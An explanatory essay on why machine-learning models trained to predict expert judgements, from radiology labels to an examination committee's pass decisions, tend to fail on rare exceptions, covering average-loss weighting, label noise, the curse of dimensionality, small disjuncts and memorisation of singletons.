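# Why machine-learning predictors of expert judgement fail on rare exceptions

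## What a predictor of expert judgement is and how an average score hides exceptions

A predictor of expert judgement is a machine-learning model that learns from cases experts have scored to predict the score an expert would give a new case. Hospitals are trying these models on X-rays, researchers use them to mark pupils' written answers, and AI developers train chatbots using models that predict human approval. The predictions often match the experts closely on common cases but often fail on exceptions, where an expert departs from the usual pattern. People usually judge a predictor by a single accuracy figure, which can hide these failures almost completely.

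### Learning from scored cases

The procedure is a form of supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with answers. Someone first describes each case by a list of input features, written x, such as a student's marks, the words of an essay, or the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray. An expert then gives the case a score, a class or a decision, which is called the expert label and written y.

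Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, set out the remaining steps. The developer picks a flexible family of functions f, often a neural network, and a loss function L that puts a number on how far the prediction f(x) lies from the label y. With squared loss, for instance, a prediction of 6 where the expert gave 8 costs 4. Training then changes the internal parameters of f in small steps so as to lower the average loss over the n training cases:

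average loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

A flexible model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on others, so a low average error on the training cases proves little. The developer therefore keeps some labelled cases out of training, as a test set, and computes the average error on those. This second average estimates how well the predictor will do on new cases, provided they resemble the test cases.

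Many current predictors start from a pretrained model, which has learned from broad data, such as text from across the internet, before it sees any expert labels for the task. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large body of radiological images. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the fine-tuning data set as labelled and smaller than the data used in pretraining, with the model still drawing on the general knowledge from its earlier training. Fine-tuning on expert labels usually keeps the same objective, a low average loss over the labelled cases.

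### Expert judgement and truth

Duarte and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a detector that distinguishes electrons from protons. A simulator generates each training case, so its label is correct by construction. An expert label records a person's judgement, which may be wrong, and training moves the predictor's output towards that judgement either way.

How much this matters depends on what the predictor is for. An examination committee has the authority to decide who passes, so a predictor of its decisions has no better target than the decisions themselves. But a radiologist can mistakenly read a scan as cancer, and a model that copied the radiologist perfectly would copy the mistake.

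Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large US hospital for 11 months as they evaluated five AI tools for radiology. All five had high reported accuracy but performed poorly in the hospital's own trials. One tool estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 0.989 against the average assessment of three paediatric radiologists, but its answers frequently diverged from the average of two of the hospital's own radiologists. The managers traced part of the trouble to how developers had collected labels. For a mammogram tool, the labelling radiologists had worked without the patient's earlier images, which practising radiologists regard as essential. The hospital's trials also relied mostly on radiologists' opinions, so the poor results are better evidence that labels from one setting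 transfer badly to another than that the tools were wrong about the patients.

Recorded outcomes are not always a better target than expert judgement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines a child-maltreatment hotline whose workers decide which calls to investigate. The deployed model predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from the home. But a child who is never removed may still be in danger, and a home visit may still help. The study found calls that workers treated as high-risk although models of removal did not reflect the risk. It proposes learning from the experts where they appear to agree and from outcomes elsewhere. This assumes that agreement indicates correctness, but experts can also agree because they share a false belief. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that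 such a belief cannot be detected from the data alone.

Experts often disagree, though. Their disagreement is part of label noise, which covers all errors and inconsistencies in expert labels and can be extensive. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had a radiologist and two radiology residents regrade 50 knee X-rays from a public repository. The panel placed 23 in a grade too uncertain to count as either healthy or arthritic. The choice of labels then changed the result of an experiment in which 51 high-school students read the images with and without AI assistance. Assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. Accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% when they were scored against the panel's labels on the 27 clear images, a difference small enough to be due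 to chance.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that two radiologists each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels they checked in two public collections of chest X-rays. Software had generated those labels, so the disagreements include both software errors and differences of opinion. Disagreement among experts may also reflect real uncertainty rather than error, as with the neurological patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), for whom nobody can ever observe the outcome in question.

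### Exceptions and the arithmetic of averages

An exception is a case that the expert judges differently from how the pattern in similar cases would suggest. Exceptions can occur alone or in groups. A subpopulation is a group of similar cases that call for the same judgement for the same reason.

On the California Science Test, for example, eighth-grade pupils write short answers that human raters score 0, 1 or 2. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained language model to predict these scores. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of their answers earned the top score. If a model learns to associate learners' wording with low scores, a scientifically sound answer written in a learner's English is an exception to that pattern. Such answers make up less than 1% of all responses.

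Suppose a test set holds 10,000 cases, of which 100 are exceptions. Predictor A below is right on 97% of the ordinary cases and none of the exceptions, yet it scores 96% overall.

| Predictor | Ordinary cases right (of 9,900) | Exceptions right (of 100) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,603 (97%) | 0 | 96.03% |
| B | 9,702 (98%) | 0 | 97.02% |
| C | 9,603 (97%) | 100 | 97.03% |
| D | 9,405 (95%) | 100 | 95.05% |

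Gaining one percentage point on the ordinary cases (predictor B) raises the average almost exactly as much as solving every exception (predictor C). Predictor D also solves every exception, but it loses two points on the ordinary cases and has the lowest average. Anyone who chose between A and D by their average would therefore choose A, which fails on every exception.

The same weighting applies during training. Wang and colleagues show that the average loss splits into one average per group, each multiplied by the group's share of the cases, and that the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, splits in the same way. If exceptions make up 1% of the cases, their average error gets a weight of 0.01, so they have a small influence on training. Still, they account for 100 of Predictor A's 397 errors, so a single correction that fixed them all would remove about a quarter of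 its errors. But if the 100 exceptions are split evenly among 50 subpopulations, a correction that fits one subpopulation fixes only two errors, and it lowers the average only if it adds fewer than two errors elsewhere.

Once training has found the model with the lowest average error in a family, no other model in that family can do better on one group of cases without doing worse on another. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives a short proof: a model that did better on one group and no worse on the rest would have a lower average error, which contradicts the starting point. Better results on the exceptions therefore require worse results on other cases, or a change in the inputs or the family of models.

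*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) constructs an example in which the choice of objective alone makes a model fail on rare cases. For a certain family of data distributions, as the share of the rare subclasses shrinks towards zero, a linear model with the lowest average loss becomes wrong on nearly every case in its worst subclass. The rare cases can still be learned, since a model of the same kind that minimises the error of the worst-off group is right on nearly all of them. However, that method requires knowing which subclass each training case belongs to, and simply giving rare cases more weight has limits. Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher, warns in *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 4* that a thousandfold weight on very rare classes introduces excessive variance, which means the predictor depends on chance features of a few examples.

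Average accuracy may barely change even when a model scores a small group more fairly. Wang and colleagues added 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners to a training set of roughly 1,400. On one question, overall accuracy rose only from 90.17% to 90.19%. Before the addition, the gap between English learners' and other pupils' mean scores was 0.028 points wider in the model's scores than in the human scores. Afterwards, it was 0.010 points wider. On the other four questions, the same addition changed the gap less, and results varied a good deal between training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

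A test set can also contain too few exceptions to measure the failure. Wang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary split of the data for one of the smaller science questions would typically leave three or fewer top-scoring learner answers to test on. Where enough cases exist, scoring subgroups separately can reveal the failure. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but roughly a third of the misses.

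### Why a predictor misses an exception

Low accuracy on exceptions can have four quite different origins, each with its own evidence and its own remedies.

The fact that decided an expert's judgement may be missing from the predictor's input. Duarte and colleagues note that, under squared loss, the best possible prediction for a given input x is the average label of all cases with that x. If an expert fails 99 of 100 cases with identical features and passes one because of something not recorded in those features, the ideal predictor gives all 100 a 1% chance of passing. More data of the same kind will only make that figure more exact. The blog 37steps describes an examination committee that probably passed one student because of such outside knowledge. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, a breast ultrasound tool used two cropped images, while physicians also considered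 clinical information that the tool never received.

Sometimes the input is complete, but the training data contain no similar case. The predictor must then extend a pattern from cases that differ in ways that matter to the expert. Such gaps are hard to avoid when each case has many features, because the data needed to cover their possible combinations grow very quickly as features are added.

A predictor can also fail because its training data contained too few similar cases. Ng imagines a diagnostic system that learns from 100,000 X-rays, only a handful of which show hernias. It can reach high accuracy on the training and test sets and still do poorly on hernias. But the number of examples doesn't by itself determine how well a model does. In the hip data of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the model found 95.7% of one type of fracture, even though that type had only 29 cases and was rarer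 than the subtle fractures. In a collection of limb X-rays, the same researchers found that a model did very well on images with metal implants, which were 11% of the abnormal cases, and much worse on degenerative joint disease, which was 43%. The signs of that disease are faint, and only 60% of its cases were labelled abnormal in the collection. Difficulty and label noise can therefore cause failures that might be blamed on rarity.

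Finally, the predictor may have learned only part of the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model for detecting a collapsed lung. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. It had used the drain as a shortcut, a feature that agrees with the label in the training data but is not the reason for it. Since 0.77 is well above guessing, the model had evidently also learned something about the lung itself. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated,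 rather than untreated patients, who can die of the condition.

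## An examination committee's decisions and the curse of dimensionality

The blog 37steps describes an examination committee that decided which students passed a two-year introductory physics programme. Each student had a mark from 1 to 10 in each of 15 subjects. The committee had no written rules, and a new member wondered whether its rules could be reconstructed from past decisions. The blog's author studied this question using the mark sheets of several hundred students, each labelled pass or fail.

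That author was probably Robert Duin, a Dutch pattern-recognition researcher, since his *Publications* include an e-book that 37Steps issued in 2015. According to the profile *Getting to know… Robert P. W. Duin, IAPR Fellow*, he studied applied physics in Delft and joined the university's pattern recognition group in 1970. According to the post, the marks were one of the first real data sets its author handled, so the case is probably about 50 years old.

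The author repeatedly split the students into training and test sets and tried several classifiers, which are predictors that output a class. Some drew a straight or curved boundary between passes and fails. The nearest-neighbour rule gave each new student the same decision as the most similar student in the training set. Another method defined boxes, each covering a range of marks in every subject.

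The classifiers made only a few errors on the test sets, mostly on students close to the pass-fail boundary. One misclassified student was far from it, with many 9s and 10s but a 2 in a key course. The student had passed, although nobody else had passed with any mark below 5. The author checked for an error in copying the handwritten files onto paper tape and found none. The committee knew about the 2 and would say only that its task was to see that the right students passed.

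The post gives two reasons for the failure. The student's marks were far from any other student's, and the committee probably knew something about the student that the marks did not show. More mark sheets might have included some similar to this student's, but they could not have supplied the committee's knowledge.

### Why hundreds of students leave the space almost empty

Fifteen marks from 1 to 10 allow 10^15 different mark sheets. A data set of 500 students would contain at most one in every 2 trillion of them. A classifier has to label the rest by their resemblance to those in the data set, so its success depends on how close the most similar ones are.

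Bourel (2019), in *Curse of dimensionality*, gives a simple way to work this out. Suppose marks were spread evenly and independently over the whole range. A box that holds a share r of the students must then span this fraction of the range in each of d subjects:

edge length = r^(1/d)

With one subject, a box holding 1% of the students spans 1% of the range of marks. With ten subjects it spans 63% of the range in each subject, and with 15 it spans about 74%, or more than six marks. So the five students out of 500 who most resemble an average student could have anything from about a 2 to about a 9 in any given subject. A box reaching only one mark either side of the average student in every subject would hold about one student in 6 billion.

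A wide box biases predictions because it averages over students who differ in ways that matter. *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification* notes that the bias can be large at a peak or trough of the true function, where the neighbours' values may all lie on the same side of the right answer. A single pass surrounded by fails is such a peak. Bourel notes that shrinking the box doesn't solve the problem, since an average over fewer cases depends more on chance.

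Distances behave just as badly. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, compared the distance from a new case to its nearest data point, Dmin, with the distance to its farthest, Dmax. They proved that if the spread of the distances shrinks towards zero relative to their average as features are added, then for any small number ε:

probability that Dmax ≤ (1 + ε) × Dmin → 1

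With many features, the nearest case can be almost as far away as the farthest. In experiments, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 features. Correlation between features does not always prevent it, since the theorem also covers an example in which every feature is correlated with every other. But the theorem does not apply when all the features are equal, because the data then lie on a line and the problem has only one dimension. Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the new case falls inside one.

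Real marks are probably correlated, but not perfectly. Students who do well in one physics course tend to do well in others, so their mark sheets should cluster around a line from uniformly low to uniformly high marks. This makes ordinary students easier to compare than the calculation with evenly spread marks suggests. But a student with a 2 among 9s and 10s is no easier to compare, because that mark sheet is far from the line.

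### What an unrestricted rule would cost to learn

The curse of dimensionality is the rapid growth in the data needed to learn an unrestricted function as the number of input features rises. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast the error can fall. Written for squared error, his rate is:

squared error ∝ n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Here n is the number of training cases, d is the number of input features, and s is the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. When s = 1, the function's value changes at most in proportion to the change in the marks. The rate is minimax, meaning that it is the best any method can guarantee for the hardest function of that smoothness. A pass-or-fail decision jumps between two values, so in the committee's case the smooth function would be the probability of passing,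 given the marks.

The formula implies that halving the squared error takes 2^((2s+d)/(2s)) times as much data. The table gives this factor for several values of s and d.

| Smoothness s | 1 feature | 3 features | 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 362 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 27 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.3 |

With s = 1 and 15 marks, a department with 500 records would need about 181,000 records to halve the squared error. Collecting them at 100 students a year would take about 1,800 years. Halving the typical size of an error means cutting the squared error to a quarter, which takes about 131,000 times as much data. The rate leaves out a constant, so it shows how slowly the error falls but not how large it was at the start.

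Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, call this shortage the "8 billion problem": however cheap computing becomes, the world can supply only a limited number of training cases. They also warn of drift, a change over time in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Both problems apply to a university department. The 37steps author complains that managers later kept changing the curriculum, and marks from different curricula cannot simply be pooled.

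### Why the classifiers did well on ordinary students

Stone's rate describes the hardest function to learn of a given smoothness, and examination committees have no reason to use a hard one. Suppose a committee passes everyone who has an average of at least 6 and no mark below 5. Learning that rule means finding two numbers, however many subjects there are. A linear classifier, which multiplies each mark by a weight and compares the total with a threshold, has 16 numbers to set for 15 subjects, and a few hundred students can be enough to set them. The real committee's rule was probably about as simple, since only one student passed with a mark below 5 and the classifiers made few errors.

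A simple rule also gives an answer for mark sheets unlike any in the training data, but the data may not determine which simple rule is right. One rule fails every student with a mark below 5. Another adds up the marks, so high marks can compensate for a low one. Both rules fail a weak student with a 2 and pass a strong student with no low marks. Only a student with very high marks and a very low one can show which rule the committee follows, and the data contained just one such student. Near-perfect accuracy on the others was therefore no evidence about how the committee would treat that student.

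### Structure that reduces the data needed

Every method for getting around the curse relies on assumptions about the function or the data. *The curse of dimensionality* explains that these methods differ in what they assume, how strong the assumption is, and how much worse they perform when it is wrong.

Stone's formula already assumes smoothness, measured by s. With 15 features, raising s from 1 to 4 reduces the data needed to halve the squared error from 362 times as much to about 7 times as much. Assuming more smoothness makes ordinary cases easier to learn, but it can make an exception harder, because a very smooth function changes gradually and the method will tend to pull its prediction for an isolated pass towards the fails around it.

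The data may also have a low intrinsic dimension, which *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) defines as the smallest number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the data locally. If 15 marks depended almost entirely on two abilities, say mathematical skill and laboratory skill, the mark sheets would lie near a two-dimensional surface in the 15-dimensional space. In *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, Nagler and Langer (2026) measure intrinsic dimension by covering the data with small boxes. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a line and quadruples the number needed to cover a surface. They prove that a suitably sized neural network, if training finds the best fit, learns at Stone's rate with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of features, apart from a logarithmic factor. With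 two dimensions and s = 1, halving the squared error would take about four times as much data, rather than 362 times as much.

Real data rarely lie exactly on such a surface, but Nagler and Langer's approximation result requires only that the data look low-dimensional at the scale of the accuracy sought. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) also cites experimental support from Pope and colleagues, who varied the intrinsic dimension of artificial images by switching off some of the random inputs to an image generator. Images with a higher intrinsic dimension took more examples to learn.

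Third, the function may be built from smaller ones. In an additive function, each mark contributes its own points, which are summed. A compositional function can have several layers. For example, a committee might form separate impressions from five theory marks, five laboratory marks and five mathematics marks, and then weigh up the three impressions. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that how fast the error falls with more data then depends on the component with the most inputs, here five, instead of on all 15 marks. With s = 1, halving the squared error would take about 11 times the data. Nagler and Langer combine both kinds of structure, so a component can be easy to learn because it has few inputs or because its inputs have a low intrinsic dimension.

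These proofs assume that training finds the best or nearly the best network, which ordinary training may not do. In *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) tested this with artificial functions whose structure they knew. In the main experiments, each function combined eight inputs through steps that mostly took two values each, and the training sets ranged from 512 to 32,768 cases. Ordinary dense networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, needed substantially more data than networks whose connections the researchers had copied from the true structure.

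Zhou and colleagues then let networks learn their own connections, by giving each neuron an adjustable position and connecting only neurons that lay close together. Across 32 randomly generated structures, this method reduced the area under the curve of error against amount of data by 27% on average compared with dense networks. Dense networks did better when the target was a single function of many inputs that could not be split into smaller parts. Even the smallest of these training sets was about as large as the committee's entire data set, and the functions had roughly half as many inputs.

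### What structure can do where there are no data

The guarantees above concern average error. Nagler and Langer, for instance, average the squared error over new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so their guarantee can hold even if every prediction is wrong in a region that contains one student in 500.

Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, looked at the error at each individual point. They considered one input x and functions with a limited slope, which corresponds to s = 1. Under mild conditions on how the data are spread, the error at x is, up to a constant, no more than:

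(log n / (n × p(x)))^(1/3)

Here p(x) is the density of training cases around x, and n × p(x) acts as a local sample size. Where the density is a thousandth of its usual value, the bound on the error is ten times as large. No method can improve on this rate across all such functions. The formula fails when the density is too small, as it is for a student with no neighbours at all. The total number of students is then a poor guide to how well a predictor will do on that student.

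An additive function can still give an answer for a new combination of values, because it learns about each feature separately and adds up the results. The main requirement is that each value appears somewhere in the training data. *SEDGE* (2026), which generates examples with new combinations of properties, makes this an explicit condition. The committee's data may have met it, since strong students had 9s and 10s, and some failing student may well have had a 2 in the key course.

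Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, tested how well this works by training models on the effects of single cancer drugs on cells and using them to predict the effects of combinations. An additive model assumes that drugs do not interact, meaning the effect of one does not depend on the dose of another. Their method, DExtrI, allows some interactions, but its guarantees need strong assumptions about the form of the interactions and how random variation enters the data.

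After training on 11,856 single-drug measurements from one collection, an ordinary neural network had a mean squared error of 2.52 on drug combinations, compared with 1.68 for an additive network and 1.05 for DExtrI. In a second, larger collection, the additive network did best, with an error of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network and 0.82 for DExtrI. These errors are measured in units of the variance of the training responses, so even the best models' typical error was about as large as the standard deviation of those responses.

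When the additive assumption is badly wrong, making it can be worse than leaving it out. Šola and colleagues also predicted the noise from an aircraft wing section, training on the 10% of measurements in which at most one feature was far from its usual value. The additive network's error on the remaining measurements was 15.0, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary network.

Even a correct additive assumption would not have been enough to predict the committee's decision. The other students with a mark below 5 all failed, so the penalty for a very low mark must be at least large enough to fail those students. But their records put no upper limit on it. They are consistent with a penalty that 14 brilliant marks could not offset, and also with one that a few 9s and 10s would cancel out. An assumption about structure can therefore produce a prediction for a region without data, but only cases from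 that region, or knowledge from outside the data, can show whether the prediction is right.

### What the mark sheets left out

Narayanan and Salganik compare a data set to a table with a row for each training case and a column for each observed input. Having too few cases means rows are missing, and unobserved inputs are missing columns. Their example is eviction, which is hard to predict from data about tenants alone because landlords differ in how readily they evict. Data on more tenants would add rows, but the table would still lack a column describing the landlord.

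The committee's members taught some of the subjects themselves and knew many students personally. According to 37steps, a student with such high marks would have attracted their attention, and failing that student would have caused a half-year delay. 37steps concludes that the committee probably relied on observations made outside the examinations. If so, even an unlimited number of mark sheets would have shown only how often students with these marks pass, not which of them the committee had reason to trust.

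The committee never confirmed this account, and its members may have relied on the marks alone. They could have reasoned that anyone with so many 9s and 10s should be forgiven one failure, whether or not they had met the student. In that case, a consistent committee would pass every other student with the same marks, whereas a committee that relied on personal knowledge would pass some and fail others.

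However, decisions could also vary because the experts are inconsistent. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that separates useful private knowledge from inconsistency. The test pairs cases with nearly identical recorded features, then repeatedly swaps the experts' predictions within randomly chosen pairs. If the original predictions match the real outcomes clearly better than the swapped ones, the experts must have used information the features do not contain.

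Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The physicians were arguably less accurate than a standard risk score with nine inputs, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions drew on useful information that the score lacked.

For the physics committee, the test would need a later outcome, such as whether each student completed the degree. The university would see that outcome mainly for students who had passed, a problem Narayanan and Salganik call selective labels. The test also needs pairs of similar cases, and the exceptional student resembled no other student. The test might show that the committee often used outside knowledge, but not that the committee used it for this student.

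Missing information matters only when it would change what someone does. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the model's decision after hearing what the person knows. The paper illustrates this with 25 pairings of five radiologists and five chest conditions. When the rewards justified acting at any probability above one half, every pairing included cases where the radiologist's reading would change the decision. When the threshold was five sixths, 18 of the 25 had no such cases, although the readings were just as informative. Similarly, a lecturer's good opinion may have turned a fail into a pass for the student with the 2, but would have changed nothing for a student with straight 8s.

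Adding the missing column, for instance by recording a tutor's assessment of every student before the committee meets, would give the predictor 16 inputs. But the predictor would also need enough cases in which the tutor's assessment had overruled the marks, and this data set may have only one.

### Can exceptions be learned?

The 37steps author concludes that it is impossible to learn from or for exceptional examples, "almost by definition". A sound argument supports this. Two committees could agree on every mark sheet in the training data and disagree only about one very unusual student who is not in it. Their decisions would produce identical training sets, so a predictor trained on either would give the same answer for that student, and the answer would be wrong for one of the committees. No learning method can avoid this if it has only marks and decisions.

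The argument depends, though, on what the data contain and what the predictor already assumes, and neither is part of the definition of an exception. The author concedes that a much larger data set might have included similar students. Describing the cases differently can also bring them closer together. Suppose the predictor received only the lowest mark and the average of the others. A student with a 4 among 8s would then be a fairly near neighbour of the student with the 2, even if their low marks were in different subjects. Someone would have to know that these two numbers mattered, but they could learn that without the labels, for example from a written rubric under which outstanding results elsewhere excuse one failure.

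Recognising that a case is unusual is easier than judging it. The student's marks were far from all the others, so a classifier could have returned the case to the committee, as the author recommends. It would still miss exceptions that don't show in the marks, such as a student with ordinary marks whom the committee fails because of something it knows privately.

The author also asks how the committee knew what to do. Its members had probably not followed the careers of earlier students with such marks, because there were hardly any. But they could ask what the examination was for and whether half a year of resits would serve any purpose, and they could ask this even about a mark sheet unlike any seen before. The training data recorded that the student had passed but included none of this reasoning.

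## Rare cases in thirty data sets and why one example is not a pattern

The examination committee's records contained only one student who passed with a very low mark. Larger data sets can contain hundreds of rare cases of different kinds, and these can cause most of a predictor's errors. This is easiest to see in programs that learn explicit rules, because anyone can count the training cases behind each rule.

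### Small rules and most of the errors

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case, such as whether the mark in mechanics is below 5, and each path through the tests is a rule that leads to a prediction. Researchers call these rules disjuncts, because the classifier is a list of rules joined by "or". The size of a disjunct is the number of training cases it classifies correctly, so a small disjunct classifies only a few correctly.

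In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss measured the errors of such rules on thirty data sets, which ranged from 57 to 21,280 cases. The study used two older programs: C4.5, which builds decision trees, and Ripper, which builds sets of if-then rules. Weiss first ran both without pruning, the step that removes rules with little support.

The Vote data set records how the 435 members of the US House of Representatives voted, and the task is to predict each member's party. These labels are not expert judgements, but a program learns from both kinds in the same way. C4.5 produced about fifty rules, of which 45 correctly covered fewer than ten training cases each. The tree misclassified 6.9% of the test cases. Rules of size 0 to 4 covered only 5.1% of the correctly classified test cases but made 73% of the errors, while the largest rule made none. (A rule can have size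 0 because C4.5 creates a branch for every possible answer to a question, even if no training case fits it.)

To compare data sets, Weiss defined a measure called error concentration. It ranks the rules from smallest to largest and plots the share of all errors made so far against the share of all correct classifications made so far. If small and large rules were equally reliable, the plot would follow the diagonal. The measure is:

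error concentration = (area between the curve and the diagonal) / (total area above the diagonal)

Area counts as negative where the curve runs below the diagonal. A value of 1 means the smallest rules make all the errors, and 0 means the errors are spread evenly. The Vote tree scored 0.848. C4.5 scored above zero on all thirty data sets, and Ripper did so on all but two.

Pruning reduced both the concentration and the total error, as these averages over the thirty data sets show:

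| Program | Error concentration, unpruned | Error concentration, pruned | Error rate, unpruned | Error rate, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 0.471 | 0.375 | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| Ripper | 0.445 | 0.206 | 19.0% | 16.9% |

But pruning deletes the rules for rare cases and leaves larger rules to classify them, which makes the larger rules less accurate. When Weiss kept only C4.5's largest rules, enough to cover half the training cases, their error rate was 12.9% with pruning and 11.4% without. Weiss also calculated that an ideal remedy, which would make the smallest rules (covering 10% of the training cases) as accurate as the rest, would have cut C4.5's average error to 15.2%. Pruning achieved less than a third of that reduction.

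More data helped common cases first. With nine times as many training cases, C4.5's error rate generally fell, but its error concentration rose on 27 of the thirty data sets. Weiss suggests that the extra cases made the large rules more accurate, while some of the new small rules may have come from rare cases the smaller sample had barely covered. But a small rule may also come from a mislabelled case rather than a real subpopulation.

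### How often a rare case appears in a sample

Suppose a subpopulation makes up a share f of all cases, and an expert labels n cases chosen at random. Then:

probability of no examples = (1 − f)^n

probability of exactly one example = n × f × (1 − f)^(n−1)

The table gives the results for 2,000 labels.

| Frequency of the subpopulation | No examples | One example | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
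| 1 in 200 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 16% | 2% |

A subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 2,000 appears once on average in a sample of 2,000 labels, but it has a 37% chance of being absent and a 37% chance of appearing exactly once. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about 6,000 labels, and a 95% chance of at least five requires about 18,300.

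One rare subpopulation hardly affects average accuracy, but many of them together do. If 400 subpopulations each have a frequency of 1 in 2,000, they make up 20% of all cases. In a sample of 2,000 cases, about 147 of these subpopulations would be missing and another 147 would appear only once. Roughly 15% of new cases would then belong to a subpopulation that the predictor had seen once or never.

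### What it costs to ignore singletons

A predictor can do nothing specific about the missing subpopulations, but it can store the labels of the singletons. Statisticians traditionally regarded this as overfitting, since a single odd label may be a fluke. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) presents a mathematical model of when storing them is worthwhile.

In the model, cases fall into N subpopulations, and all cases in a subpopulation have the same correct label. The learner isn't told how common each subpopulation is. The model draws each frequency at random from a list of possible values, then rescales them to add up to 1. It draws the labels separately, and the labels of some subpopulations reveal little about those of others. The learner then receives n labelled cases, some of which are singletons.

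Feldman defines how far a learner has memorised the label of case i by comparing two rounds of training:

memorisation of case i = P(model gives case i its recorded label after training on all n cases) − P(model gives case i its recorded label after training without case i)

The score uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as random starting values. If a model gives the recorded label 95% of the time with the case in the training set and 10% without it, the score is the difference, 0.85. An ordinary case scores near zero because the other cases are enough to predict its label.

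The main result, for correctly labelled data, sets a minimum price for failing to fit singletons:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. With α for a subpopulation's frequency and E for the average over possible frequencies:

τ₁ = E[α² × (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α × (1 − α)^(n−1)]

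The denominator is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once, so the fraction is the average of α weighted by that chance. The bound holds because a model that gets a singleton wrong will also get future cases from the same subpopulation wrong, and these occur with frequency α.

The learner cannot identify which singletons are worth storing. In one of Feldman's examples, scaled to 2,000 labels, half of all cases come from 1,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in 2,000. The other half come from two million subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in 4 million. The sample would contain about 368 singletons from the more common subpopulations and 1,000 from the rarer ones. Storing one of the 1,000 is almost useless, because another case like it will probably never arrive. But nothing in the data distinguishes these from the 368 useful ones, since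 each has appeared once, so the learner has to store all 1,368 to benefit from the 368.

For a more realistic long tail, Feldman uses Zipf's distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With N = n = 50,000, about 17% of the training cases are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes and the model guesses on singletons, it gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest achievable error of about 15%. With two classes, guessing is right half the time and adds about 4 points. If no subpopulations had frequencies near 1/n, ignoring singletons would add almost no error, however many there were.

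This seems to conflict with Weiss's study, where pruning lowered the average error even though it removes the rules that fit singletons. Label noise may explain the difference. When Feldman's model includes label noise, failing to fit a singleton adds less error as its recorded label becomes less trustworthy. Consistent with this, pruning raised C4.5's error from 0.3% to 0.6% on a chess endgame data set, where the rules of the game determine the correct label.

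The theory also depends on the definition of memorisation. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that under some definitions a learner can avoid memorising the data by compressing the finished model in a suitable way.

### What one stored label can do

Real cases are rarely identical, so a stored label is useful only if the model gives similar cases the same answer. Feldman calls this coupling and argues that nearest-neighbour rules and neural networks are likely to have it. A nearest-neighbour rule that stored the committee's exceptional pass would also pass a later student with almost the same marks.

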